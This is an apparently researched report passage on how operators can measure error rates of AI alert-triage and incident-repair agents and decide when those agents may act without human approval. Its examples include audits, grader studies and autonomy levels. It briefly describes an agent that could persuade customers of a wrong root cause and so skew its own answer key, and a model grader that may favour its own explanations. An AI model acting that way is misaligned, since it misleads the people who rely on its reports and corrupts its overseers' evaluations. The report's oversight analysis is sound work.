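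Prompts that tell people to think harder have had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several of these prompts on writing tasks in which some of the AI's plans contained errors. People who had to examine the plan's assumptions overlooked errors least often, and those who considered "what if" questions overlooked them most often. That was the only statistically significant difference between the groups.

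Results from emails, mazes and writing may not carry over to a company's own engineers, so the company could test its engineers directly. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes deliberately making an AI system's output worse and observing whether staff follow it. For alerts, the company could add a few old incidents to the review queue, each with a false recommendation to dismiss it, and count how many of these recommendations the engineers reject. The organizers would need to keep the drill away from live repairs and correct the false advice afterwards.

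## How can an operator measure the error rate when nobody checks each answer?

An operator can estimate the error rate by having people check a random sample of the system's decisions, which has to include dismissed alerts. Because wrong dismissals are rare, a useful audit takes hundreds or thousands of checks, and most changes to the system require a new audit. Replaying old incidents or injecting faults takes fewer checks but measures something slightly different from the live error rate.

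### What escalated alerts can't reveal

Checking only the escalated alerts measures precision, not the miss rate. In the first example, engineers would find 80 real alerts among the 200 escalated whether the miss rate was 20% (20 real alerts among the 800 dismissed) or 80% (320 real alerts).

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that, for any filter that selects items for later review, checking the selected items puts no useful limit on what the filter left out, no matter how many are checked, so somebody also has to look at the excluded items.

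*AI Root Cause Analysis*, a 2026 guide from the incident-management company incident.io, recommends tools with more than 80% precision even if their recall is lower, because wrong suggestions destroy trust during an outage. That standard may suit a tool that suggests causes to an engineer, but an operator who applied it to triage would have no measure of missed problems.

### Replaying past incidents

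The same guide recommends running old incidents with known causes through the system. This takes little effort and can be repeated, but later information can leak into the test. If a replay of the slow checkout includes the configuration history up to the repair, the agent will see somebody raise the connection limit back to 100, which reveals the cause.

Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this when they tested agents on 12 software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks for *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*. They gave the agents the source code as it stood just before each fix, withheld all later history, and tuned the agents' instructions on other incidents.

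A model may also remember a published incident from its training. Jajodia and colleagues reworded the public exercises in SIABench and renamed the files, then tested some models on exercises published after their training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60% of questions correctly in one newer set, compared with an average of 71% in the main test, and GPT-4o answered 37% correctly, compared with 58%. The newer exercises may have been harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had memorized the older ones. Models are less likely to have seen an operator's private incidents in training.

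A company has to save telemetry soon after an incident, before it expires, and has to include data unrelated to the cause. Barton explains in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* that Datadog at first saved only the signals directly connected to the cause, which made its agent look more accurate than it was in real investigations. Adding unrelated services and background errors lowered the pass rate by roughly 11%. Datadog also had to discard many of its early test cases, reducing their number by 35%.

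The recorded cause can be wrong too. Datadog builds its answer key partly from customers' feedback on the agent's investigations, and the agent helps turn that feedback into a full account of the cause. If the agent persuades a customer of a wrong cause, that cause could enter the answer key, and repeating it in later replays could count as a success. Barton reports that the company compared these accounts with human judgments, but gives no figures for how well they agreed.

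Replays are therefore better for comparing versions of a system than for estimating its live error rate. They also include only incidents that somebody noticed, so an operator can't use them to measure how often a model dismisses problems that nobody else would notice.

### Silent running, injected faults and later outages

In a silent trial, the model processes live alerts and records its decisions, while engineers do their usual work without seeing those decisions. Because the alerts are live, the model can't use information that only became available later, and real and harmless alerts arrive in their usual proportions. But the model's decisions are scored against the engineers', so problems that the engineers miss aren't counted. Suppose 100 alerts are real and the engineers catch 85 of them. The model misses 20, including 12 that the engineers also miss. The measured miss rate is 8 out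 of 85, or 9%, when the true rate is 20%. To correct this, the operator has to audit some of the alerts that both the engineers and the model dismissed.

An operator can inject faults deliberately, so it knows which problems are real and can create as many as it needs. If the model dismisses none of 300 injected problems, its miss rate for such problems is probably below 1%. If only 1% of ordinary alerts are real, the operator would have to wait for 30,000 of them to get 300 real ones. However, the result applies only to the kinds of fault injected, which are often simpler than natural failures.

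The operator also has to confirm that each fault had an effect, as Wang and colleagues did, because a model is right to dismiss an alert about a fault that had none. An operator that doesn't want to break its live system could instead add copies of old, confirmed alerts to the queue, as long as the model's searches return the telemetry from the time of the original alerts.

After each outage, the operator can look for earlier alerts about the same fault that the model dismissed. This takes almost no work and finds the misses that did harm. The count is a minimum, because some missed problems clear up by themselves and others stay hidden for months. It also makes the model's recent performance look too good, because the latest misses have had less time to cause an outage.

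### How many dismissed alerts to audit

A random audit of dismissals avoids most of these biases, but it needs a large sample. If a share p of dismissals is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an audit that finds no errors puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n. That limit is about 1% after 300 checks and 0.1% after 3,000. Each error found raises the limit.

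| Wrong dismissals found | Upper limit, 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.47% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.77% | 0.26% |

These figures are shares of dismissals, not shares of real alerts missed. In the earlier calculation at a base rate of 1%, GPT-4.1 missed 40% of real alerts, yet only 0.41% of its dismissals were wrong. An operator who audited 100 of those dismissals would find no errors about two times in three, and would have to audit about 730 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

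Showing that a model misses few problems takes far more work. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 alerts are real and the operator wants evidence that the miss rate is below 5%. The operator has to rule out 50 missed problems among roughly 99,000 dismissals, which takes about 5,900 checks without finding an error (3 × 99,000 / 50). At five minutes each, those checks take nearly 500 hours. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that for any valid audit, even when there are no misses to find, the number of checks has to grow in proportion to the number of dismissals divided by the number of misses to rule out.

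Lawyers have the same problem when software selects documents for a lawsuit. Their term for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant is elusion. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, warn that samples of about this size give only a coarse estimate of recall. Likewise, if an operator checks 2,400 dismissed alerts and finds no errors, up to 0.125% of all dismissals could still be wrong. In the example above, that would be 124 of the 1,000 real alerts, a miss rate of 12%.

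### Auditing some alerts more than others

Most of the alerts in a simple random sample are routine. The operator can audit a larger share of the riskier dismissals, such as those the model was unsure about, but then has to weight the results. Each audited alert's weight is the number of dismissals of its kind divided by the number of those that were audited.

| Kind of dismissal | Dismissed | Audited | Found wrong | Weight | Estimated wrong |
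|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close calls | 2,000 | 500 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Routine | 48,000 | 480 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 50,000 | 980 | 11 | — | 140 |

Without the weights, the error rate would appear to be 11 in 980, or 1.1%. The weighted estimate is 140 in 50,000, or 0.28%. If the model also escalated 560 real alerts in the same period, its estimated miss rate is 140 / (140 + 560), or 20%.

This estimate is very uncertain because a single error found in the routine checks accounts for 100 of the estimated 140 misses. One error in 480 checks is compatible with about 3 to 550 wrong dismissals among the 48,000. Even if the figure for close calls were exact, the miss rate could be as low as 7% or just over 50%. The operator would learn more from extra routine checks than from extra checks on close calls. Weighting can't estimate the errors in a kind of alert that the operator never audits.

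### Mistakes by the auditors

Auditors need to judge each alert without knowing what the model decided. Grossman and Cormack argue that knowing an earlier decision can sway reviewers, and that there is then no limit on how wrong the estimate can be. In Bono's phishing trial, seeing the agent's wrong "harmless" verdict had a similar effect on analysts. Auditors can guess the verdict if they receive only dismissed alerts, so the operator should mix in some escalated ones.

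Auditors also mistake harmless alerts for real ones, which can greatly inflate the estimated error rate when wrong dismissals are rare. If 0.41% of dismissals are wrong, an audit of 730 would include about three errors. An auditor who mistakenly flags 1% of the harmless alerts would add about seven, which would more than triple the estimate. A second auditor should therefore check every alert the first one flags.

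### Small tests and errors with a shared cause

The same statistics apply to published test results. In SIABench's smaller set, each model found four of five attacks. That is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 38% to 96%. *ARGUS* named the right cause in all ten of its fault-injection scenarios, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. ITBench-AA's top score in May 2026 was 47% on 59 tasks. If each task counts as simply right or wrong, the margin of error is

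1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 / 59) = 0.127,

or about 13 points either way. Partial credit would make it somewhat smaller. Running each task three times doesn't turn 59 tasks into 177, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

Alerts can overlap in the same way. Suppose that an operator's 3,000 audited dismissals come from 100 automatic jobs, with 30 alerts from each. If the model misunderstands one alert from a job, it will probably misunderstand the others. The usual correction is

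effective sample size = n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

where k is the number of alerts per group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.5, the 3,000 checks are worth only 194 independent ones. A clean audit would then support an error rate below about 1.5%, not 0.1%.

A single detection rule can produce most of the alerts, as it did for the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH. The operator therefore learns more by auditing a few alerts from each of many jobs, rules and weeks than by auditing many from one busy night.

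### Changes that restart the count

An audit measures only the system that made the audited decisions. The guarantees that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive hold only if the operator fixes the filter and the audit rule before looking at the audit results. If the operator finds three wrong dismissals and rewrites the prompt to prevent them, it needs new cases to show that the new prompt works.

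A small change to an agent can affect many kinds of investigation. Barton describes a feature that gave Datadog's agent the name of the affected service at the start. It worked in a handful of test cases, but it brought in many irrelevant signals and caused widespread failures in other kinds of investigation. A later change to how the agent used its tools did well on a small set of cases but worse on the full set. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, Datadog found that some types of investigation improved and others got worse. The company now runs its full test set every week and whenever a new model becomes available.

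A company can't always avoid changes by keeping an old model. Jajodia and colleagues couldn't run Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their newest exercises because it had been retired in October 2025. Even if the model stays the same, the alerts change as the company adds services and detection rules.

Frequent updates can make strict targets impossible to verify. A team that audits 50 dismissals a day needs 60 days to audit 3,000, so if it changes the prompt every month, it will never audit 3,000 from one version.

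The operator can save some work by running the old and new versions on the same stored alerts. If the new version dismisses 200 alerts that the old one escalated, auditors can check all 200. The old version also dismissed the rest of the new version's dismissals, so the old audit's upper limit on the number of misses still applies to them. These results cover only the stored alerts, so the operator still needs a fresh sample to learn how the new version handles future ones.

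### How well a language model can grade diagnoses

Replays and fault injection can produce thousands of diagnoses, more than engineers have time to grade. Language models grade reliably when they only have to look for specific known facts. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a model to decide whether reported software flaws matched known vulnerabilities. The model agreed with two human experts on 48 of 50 reports and wrongly rejected the other two. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for agents that respond to break-ins, compared model graders with a security expert on 60 items from a detailed marking scheme. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the expert's, and the models were slightly stricter.

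How closely models' judgments match people's also depends on the criterion. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a small study of 24 explanations of program failures, models and people largely agreed on the criteria about causes and useful actions, but agreed less on whether an explanation was brief enough.

Full root-cause explanations are harder to grade, even for experts. Seegers and colleagues asked two Volvo engineers and two language models to grade the three leading explanations for each of the 12 truck failures. All four graders knew the actual fix. An explanation counted as correct if it identified the right defect, even if part of the mechanism was wrong.

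| Grader | Failures with a correct explanation, of 12 |
|---|---|
| First engineer | 9 |
| Second engineer | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 |

The same answers were therefore 33% or 75% accurate, depending on which engineer graded them. The models gave exactly the same score as an engineer for 25% to 39% of explanations, about as often as the two engineers matched each other (31%). Claude accepted an explanation for the same nine failures as the first engineer. It had also generated the explanations, so it may have favored its own work, though the first engineer's agreement makes that less likely to be the only reason it accepted them.

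The models rated the timelines that the system produced for each failure more leniently than the engineers did. Both models rated all 12 as useful enough to narrow the search to the right area, while each engineer gave that rating to only nine.

Comparing the system's answer with the code that engineers changed also doesn't reliably show whether the answer is right. For three of the 12 failures, the system named a file or module that was part of the fix, but neither engineer accepted its explanation. For another, both engineers accepted an explanation that named none of the changed code, because the fix was spread over 17 files.

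An operator can correct for a grader's known mistakes. Let a be the share of right diagnoses that the grader accepts, and w the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Then

true accuracy = (share accepted − w) / (a − w).

If the grader accepts 60% of all diagnoses, including 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, the true accuracy is (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 53%. Engineers have to measure those last two rates by grading a random sample themselves, and they should first agree on what counts as right.

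This method works much less well for dismissed alerts. A grader that wrongly flags only 2% of harmless alerts would produce about 20 false alarms per 1,000 dismissals, compared with about four real misses if 0.41% of dismissals are wrong. The grader also has no known answer to compare with, so it is a second triage model and may dismiss a real alert for the same reason as the first. It can help people choose which dismissals to audit more often, as long as they also audit a random sample of those it considers harmless.

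## What error rate would justify acting with or without human review?

The acceptable error rate varies by decision because it depends on how much harm a mistake does compared with what a correct answer saves. With the illustrative figures used below, an agent could roll back releases without approval if it were right a third of the time, but it would have to be right about 97% of the time to switch a live database to its standby copy. Published accuracy is high enough for the rollback in several tests, but too low for the database switch in all of them.

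### Acting on a diagnosis

Let p be the probability that a diagnosis is right. Let B be the gain from acting on a right diagnosis at once instead of handing the case to an engineer, and H the extra harm from acting on a wrong one. Compared with handing the case over, acting alone gains pB − (1 − p)H on average, so it pays when

p > H / (H + B).

Suppose a correct automatic repair ends an outage 20 minutes sooner than an engineer would, and a wrong one prolongs it by 10 hours. The agent then has to be right 600/620, or 96.8%, of the time. If a wrong repair prolongs the outage by only 20 minutes, 50% is enough.

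*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule in different notation. If c₁ is the loss from escalating a case and c₂ is the loss from acting wrongly, the agent should act when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c₁/c₂. Here c₁ is B and c₂ is H + B. The paper also shows that overconfidence lowers the effective threshold by the same amount. An agent that overstates its confidence by five percentage points, and acts whenever it reports at least 96.8%, will accept some diagnoses that are right only 91.8% of the time. Acting on one of these loses 31 minutes on average.

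An operator shouldn't leave this comparison to the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations, told them how accurate each prediction was likely to be, and let them act or escalate. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once the stated accuracy reached about 53%, while Llama 3.3 70B still tended to escalate when it was close to 100%. If a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation, the model should act only when its likely accuracy is above 75%. GPT-5-mini chose the lower-cost option 65% of the time before it was told the costs, and 87% of the time when it was told them and could reason for longer. Ordinary software would apply the threshold correctly every time, though it would still need a reliable value for p.

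The formula also assumes that the engineer always gets the repair right. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an expected-value analysis in NASA's archive, instead compares the misses and false alarms of both. Let g be the probability that the engineer's repair is right, and suppose that a wrong repair does the same damage whoever makes it. The agent should then act when

p > g − B / (H + B).

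In the example, the agent can be up to 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the engineer. If the engineer is right 90% of the time, the agent must be right at least 86.8% of the time.

A delayed human response lowers the threshold further. If nobody can respond for an hour, B rises from 20 minutes to 80, and the agent needs to be right 88% of the time. If nobody can respond for eight hours, it needs to be right only 55% of the time.

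**Rare catastrophes** raise the threshold. Suppose that one wrong repair in 100 destroys data and loses 1,000 hours, while the others still lose 10 each. The average harm roughly doubles to 19.9 hours, and the threshold rises to 98.4%. A trial would probably not reveal the problem, because an agent that is right 95% of the time would destroy data about once in 2,000 actions. A trial of 200 actions would include no such loss about nine times in ten. If one loss could end the business, as deleting a database with no backups might, the operator should not rely on the average and should withhold the permission altogether.

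**Correlated errors** matter when several mistakes together do more harm than the same mistakes apart. An agent that misreads one pattern might restart 20 services within minutes and leave too few running to carry the traffic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a simple model of this. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, r the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the rate at which unreviewed errors make later ones worse. Then

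cost per action = r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

When the expected harm h is below the review cost r, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is (r − h)/(2βh), capped at 100%. In the book-length treatment's examples, that share is 78% when the expected harm is a third of the review cost, but only 8% when it is 80%. If the expected harm exceeds the review cost, humans should review every action. Operators would have to estimate β for their own systems, which would probably be difficult.

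### Leaving dismissed alerts unread

For a dismissal, let r be the cost of reviewing it, M the cost of missing a real problem, and w the share of dismissals that are wrong. If reviewers catch every error, a review saves wM on average, so leaving dismissals unreviewed pays when

w < r / M.

For example, a ten-minute review at $90 an hour costs $15. If a miss costs $1,000, the operator can accept up to 1.5% wrong dismissals without review, and if it costs $5,000, up to 0.3%. At a base rate of 1%, 0.41% of GPT-4.1's dismissals with the direct prompt would be wrong. Skipping review is therefore acceptable at $1,000 per miss, where the expected loss is $4.10 per dismissal, but not at $5,000, where it is $20.50.

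The rule can accept the same model even though it misses 40% of real alerts, because real alerts are rare in this example and reading 99,000 harmless ones to find the misses is expensive. When real alerts are rare, w is roughly the base rate b times the miss rate m, so the highest acceptable miss rate is about r/(bM). At $5,000 per miss, this limit is about 3% if one alert in ten is real and 30% if one in 100 is. If one in 1,000 is real, any miss rate is acceptable under the rule, even that of a program that dismisses every alert. Reading such an alert costs $15 and prevents $5 of harm on average, so the operator should probably fix the alerting rule that raises it.

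A miss rate may cost little enough to tolerate even when a better one is available. AIDA, the system of agents that Tsegai and colleagues designed, would miss about 31 of 1,000 real alerts at this base rate instead of 404, but would escalate about 1,100 more harmless ones. At the same illustrative costs, AIDA would prevent $1.9 million of harm for $16,000 of extra reading. Its real advantage is probably smaller, because its designers had studied the alerts used to test it.

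M also has to include rare disasters. If one miss in 1,000 leads to a $10 million break-in, M rises from $5,000 to $15,000 and the limit falls to 0.1%. Delay also raises M, because a failed backup that nobody notices for a month does more harm than one that triggers another alert the next night.

Several alerts about the same failure make a miss less harmful, but only if the model's mistakes are independent. With a 40% miss rate, a model would dismiss all five alerts about a failure 1% of the time if its mistakes were independent and 40% of the time if it treated all five alike. Tsegai and colleagues found signs that misses cluster. Of the 26 attack alerts that all five of their simpler methods missed, 20 came from the WordPress scan, which produced only 94 of the 225 attack alerts.

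### Paying for a review

Reviewers don't catch every error. If they catch a share c of them, and a mistake costs H, review pays only when the error rate e is high enough:

e > r / (cH).

For dismissals, H equals M. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts rejected 54% of the agent's planted wrong dismissals. With that catch rate, c, the limit for a $5,000 miss rises from 0.3% to 0.56%, and reviewing GPT-4.1's dismissals would cost more than it saves. The operator would still lose money on the misses, so improving the model or the review would be better than just stopping the review. The operator has to measure c while reviewers can see the model's answers, as Bono did.

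During an outage, the delay from waiting for approval usually matters more than the engineer's time. Suppose approval takes 5 minutes, the engineer catches half of the wrong repairs, and a wrong repair still wastes 10 hours. Review then saves time overall if the agent is wrong more than 1.7% of the time (5 minutes / 300 minutes). If the engineer needs 30 minutes to wake up and respond, that threshold rises to 10%.

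Approval also has to compete with letting the engineer investigate from the start. If d is the wait for approval, approving the agent's repairs is better than investigating alone when

e < (B − d) / (B + (1 − c)H).

This assumes that an engineer who rejects a repair needs the full 20 minutes to find the right one. With the figures above, the best arrangement depends on the agent's accuracy and on the reviewer.

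| Errors the engineer catches | Agent acts alone | Engineer approves each repair | Engineer investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Above 98.3% | 95.3% to 98.3% | Below 95.3% |
| 90% | Above 99.1% | 81.3% to 99.1% | Below 81.3% |
| 99% | Above 99.2% | 42.3% to 99.2% | Below 42.3% |

An agent that is right half the time is therefore useful for proposing dangerous repairs only if engineers catch nearly all its mistakes. If they catch fewer, it would be better for the agent to supply evidence and let the engineers choose the repair.

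The calculation ignores correct repairs that the engineer wrongly rejects. If the engineer who catches half the errors also rejects one correct repair in ten, and each wrong rejection wastes 20 minutes, the error rate at which review becomes worthwhile rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

### Four decisions

The costs in this table are illustrative, and operators should replace them with their own. The measured figures come from different systems and rarely match the decision exactly.

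| Decision | Gain if right | Harm if wrong | Accuracy needed | Nearest measured figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group duplicate alerts | $3 | $30 | 91% | Engineers accepted 81% of proposals to merge alert rules |
| Dismiss an alert | $15 | $5,000 for the miss | 99.7% of dismissals | 99.6% for GPT-4.1, at a base rate of 1% |
| Roll back a release | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 33% | About 40% of first hypotheses right at Meta |
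| Fail over a database | 20 minutes | 10 hours | 96.8% | 87% on RCAtlas's screened cases |

**Grouping duplicate alerts** saves an engineer about two minutes, but a wrong grouping can hide a separate problem behind a familiar one. The closest evidence comes from AlertGuardian, which also proposes changes to a company's alert rules. Yu and colleagues report that engineers accepted 158 of its 194 proposals to merge duplicate rules. That is 81%, below the required 91%, and an accepted proposal isn't necessarily right. But merging two rules affects every later alert, while grouping only changes how the alerts appear on the screen. If the grouped alerts stay visible and a mistake therefore costs $10, the required accuracy falls to 77%.

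The same system did much worse on other proposals. Engineers accepted 28% to 29% of proposals to combine similar rules, 23% to 25% of those to change an alert's threshold, and 8% to 14% of those to limit an alert to certain times. These figures support the company's requirement that an engineer approve all of them.

**Dismissing an alert** without review is borderline for GPT-4.1 at these costs. AIDA would easily meet the threshold, with 99.97% of its dismissals correct at the same base rate. Both results come from one staged attack, so they are weak evidence about operational alerts. AlertGuardian's miss rate is unknown.

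To **roll back a release**, the agent only has to pick the right release, not explain why it failed. If the rollback doesn't help, the operator loses a few minutes and reinstalls the newer version. On these assumptions, Meta's 40% is enough, although that figure covers all kinds of causes, not just releases.

However, rollbacks can do more harm than this. If a wrong rollback loses two hours instead of 10 minutes, the required accuracy rises to 86%. *AI in SRE*, a paper on Google's operations, warns that AI-written code increases the number of changes between versions, so going back to the last version that worked may also remove security patches and unrelated bug fixes. It recommends turning off the faulty function with a feature flag instead, which leaves the other changes in place.

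**Failing over a database** moves its work to a standby copy. If the copy is out of date, the switch can lose recent orders or leave two conflicting records of them. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 reached 96%, close to the required 96.8%, but only in cases where it had collected all the necessary evidence. In live use, the operator would need a reliable way to recognize those cases, and even then the evidence might not include how far behind the standby copy is.

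A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a successful repair either. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested repairs on injected faults in TrainTicket in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*. A language model acting without any safety check succeeded 72.4% of the time, and 21.4% of its actions failed or made matters worse. At those rates, letting the model act alone is worthwhile only if a failed repair does less than 3.4 times as much harm as a successful one does good. A fixed list of repairs for each fault did slightly better, succeeding 76.1% of the time and failing 18.3%.

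### What the published thresholds rest on

incident.io's target of more than 80% precision is one of the few numerical ones. *AI Root Cause Analysis* accepts a recall of about 60% alongside it, on the grounds that an engineer who gets no useful suggestion simply continues the investigation. The company sells a tool that suggests causes, and the guide gives no experiment behind either number.

The guide's examples imply a target much lower than 80%. It describes a wrong lead that wastes 10 minutes and claims that a good assistant saves 30. By the first formula, following a suggestion saves time on average if it is right more than 25% of the time. An 80% threshold would make sense if a wrong suggestion wasted four times as much time as a right one saves. The case for 80% therefore depends on the claim that wrong suggestions destroy trust, which is plausible, but the guide doesn't measure it.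 Its recommended test uses only 5 to 10 past incidents, and eight right answers in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

Dai and colleagues set a budget of 10% for repairs that fail or make matters worse. They treat this figure as the operator's choice and don't derive it from the cost of an outage. Their system slightly exceeded the budget, at 11.2%, and sent 36.5% of cases to a human. If the 11.2% is a share of all decisions, including the escalated cases, at least 17.6% of the repairs the system carried out failed. That would be a fairly small improvement on the 21.4% failure rate without a safety check.

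Google ties permissions to levels instead of a published error rate. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five:

- At L0, humans do everything.
- At L1, software monitors and investigates, and a human decides and acts.
- At L2, an agent can carry out a repair after a human approves it.
- At L3, it acts without approval in specific, well-defined situations.
- At L4, it plans several steps and changes its approach if a repair fails.

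Google's incident agent works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. To gain autonomy, an agent needs "statistically significant success rates" on incidents for which human experts have confirmed the correct repair. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give the required rate. Statistical significance alone isn't enough, because with enough cases a 60% success rate is significantly better than 50% but still far too low for a database failover. They do score strictly, counting a proposed rollback as correct only if it names the exact program and version.

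A separate program checks each action before it runs and can return an agent from L3 to L2 when conditions are risky, for example when a regional traffic peak makes it dangerous to take servers out of service. This fits the formulas well because H for the same action changes from hour to hour.

Microsoft offers a simpler choice for its Azure agent, which asks before changing infrastructure in Review mode and acts immediately in Autonomous mode, according to *Run Modes*. The company recommends Review for incidents in live systems, but new incident response plans default to Autonomous, so an operator who keeps the default could give the agent more freedom than Microsoft advises. The choice matters because the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its access permissions allow, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*.

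Microsoft suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the kinds that the operator always approves. If a problem comes up twice a week, the operator will have approved eight proposals after four weeks. Eight approvals in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 31%, even if the operator judged every proposal correctly. The operator may also have stopped checking proposals before approving them.

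Other proposals set limits by the kind of action. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a system for security teams, lets an agent take reversible steps alone, such as isolating an email, but requires a human for permanent ones, such as wiping data. The agent must also prepare a way to undo each action. *When Should a DevOps Agent Act Without Human Approval*, a trade article, calls reversibility the most important factor and recommends full autonomy only after the agent has a documented record at the next lower level of autonomy. *Security Autonomy Matrix* sets what an agent may do for each task and, separately, how independently it may do it. These are sensible ways to limit H, but none gives an error rate.

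### Why modest accuracy can be enough

Reversible actions justify autonomy even at low accuracy because a mistake does little harm. Dai and colleagues compare restarting a database with clearing a cache, when each has a 70% chance of success. They score how easily an operator can undo each action, giving the restart 0.25 and the cache clearing 0.98. If wrongly clearing the cache loses 5 minutes and a right decision saves 20, the agent breaks even when it is right 20% of the time. For a restart with the same gain and a possible loss of 10 hours, 70% is far too low.

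Checking a repair before it runs can also reduce harm without improving the diagnosis. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) first tried each proposed repair on a simulated copy of a social network. When a language model acted directly, the system recovered in 64% of trials, and the repairs disrupted 25.6% of services that had been healthy. With the check, it recovered in 87.4% of trials and the repairs disrupted 5.2%, but humans had to decide on 35% of the actions. The test covered only five kinds of fault, each repeated 100 times.

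Waiting for a person can be worse than accepting some mistakes. At night, or when one team is handling several failures at once, acting immediately may save hours instead of minutes. An operator could let an agent restart a service at 3 a.m. but require approval at noon.

For many alerts, nobody would do the review anyway. Yu and colleagues describe a gaming system that produced about 300,000 alerts a day before AlertGuardian's filter cut them to 15,000. Reading the other 285,000 at ten minutes each would take nearly 6,000 engineers working eight-hour days. The filter has an F1 score of 0.92 for critical alerts, so its recall could be as low as 85%. Missing 15% of critical alerts would be serious, but engineers who face 300,000 alerts a day miss some too. Fixing the alert rules also helps, and doesn't depend on a model judging each alert. Engineers accepted almost 100 rule changes for this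 system, which Yu and colleagues credit with removing over 50,000 false alerts a day.

### Why high accuracy may not be enough

The gain from autonomy shrinks if engineers already have good tools. In controlled comparisons at Google, giving engineers a suggested cause was enough to cut the average time to stop an incident's damage by 10%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit dashboards that gather the relevant evidence with a 44% reduction for the incidents they cover. If an engineer with such a dashboard needs 11 minutes instead of 20, an agent acting alone saves less time, and the accuracy required for the database failover rises from 96.8% to 98.2%. An operator should therefore compare an autonomous agent with an engineer who has the agent's evidence.

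A safety check can also approve a harmless-looking repair to the wrong service. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their system scores each action as

1 − (blast radius / largest blast radius) × (1 − reversibility),

where the blast radius measures how much traffic the action could disrupt, and the largest is that of the most disruptive repair under consideration. An action runs automatically if it scores at least 0.6. The score doesn't include the probability that the diagnosis is right. A configuration rollback has a reversibility of 0.90, so it always passes, however much traffic it affects. A restart, at 0.10, passes if its blast radius is less than 44% of the largest. An action can therefore pass just because the alternatives are worse.

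Stricter limits reduce harm but also give up much of the benefit. When Cai and colleagues raised the minimum score from 0.3 to 0.9, the rate of harm fell from 12% to below 2%, but recovery fell from 94% to 65% and the share of actions that needed a human rose from 5% to 80%.

A good safety record is also hard to interpret without a count of attempts. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports that its safety checks prevented every critical incident and that automatic rollbacks were needed in a "small percentage" of attempts. Before relying on a vendor's record, an operator should ask how many actions it covers and how many of them were dangerous.

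Autonomy may also weaken the skills of the engineers who have to take over when it fails. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that preserving manual repair skills is counterproductive when automation has taken over routine work, and that engineers should focus on designing the limits on what agents can do. But Google's agent hands a case to a human when it can't find the cause, and engineers can stop all agents during a complex outage. Engineers who no longer handle routine incidents would then have to diagnose the hardest ones with less practice. That could lower g, the engineer's own accuracy, and make the agent look better by comparison even if it hasn't improved.
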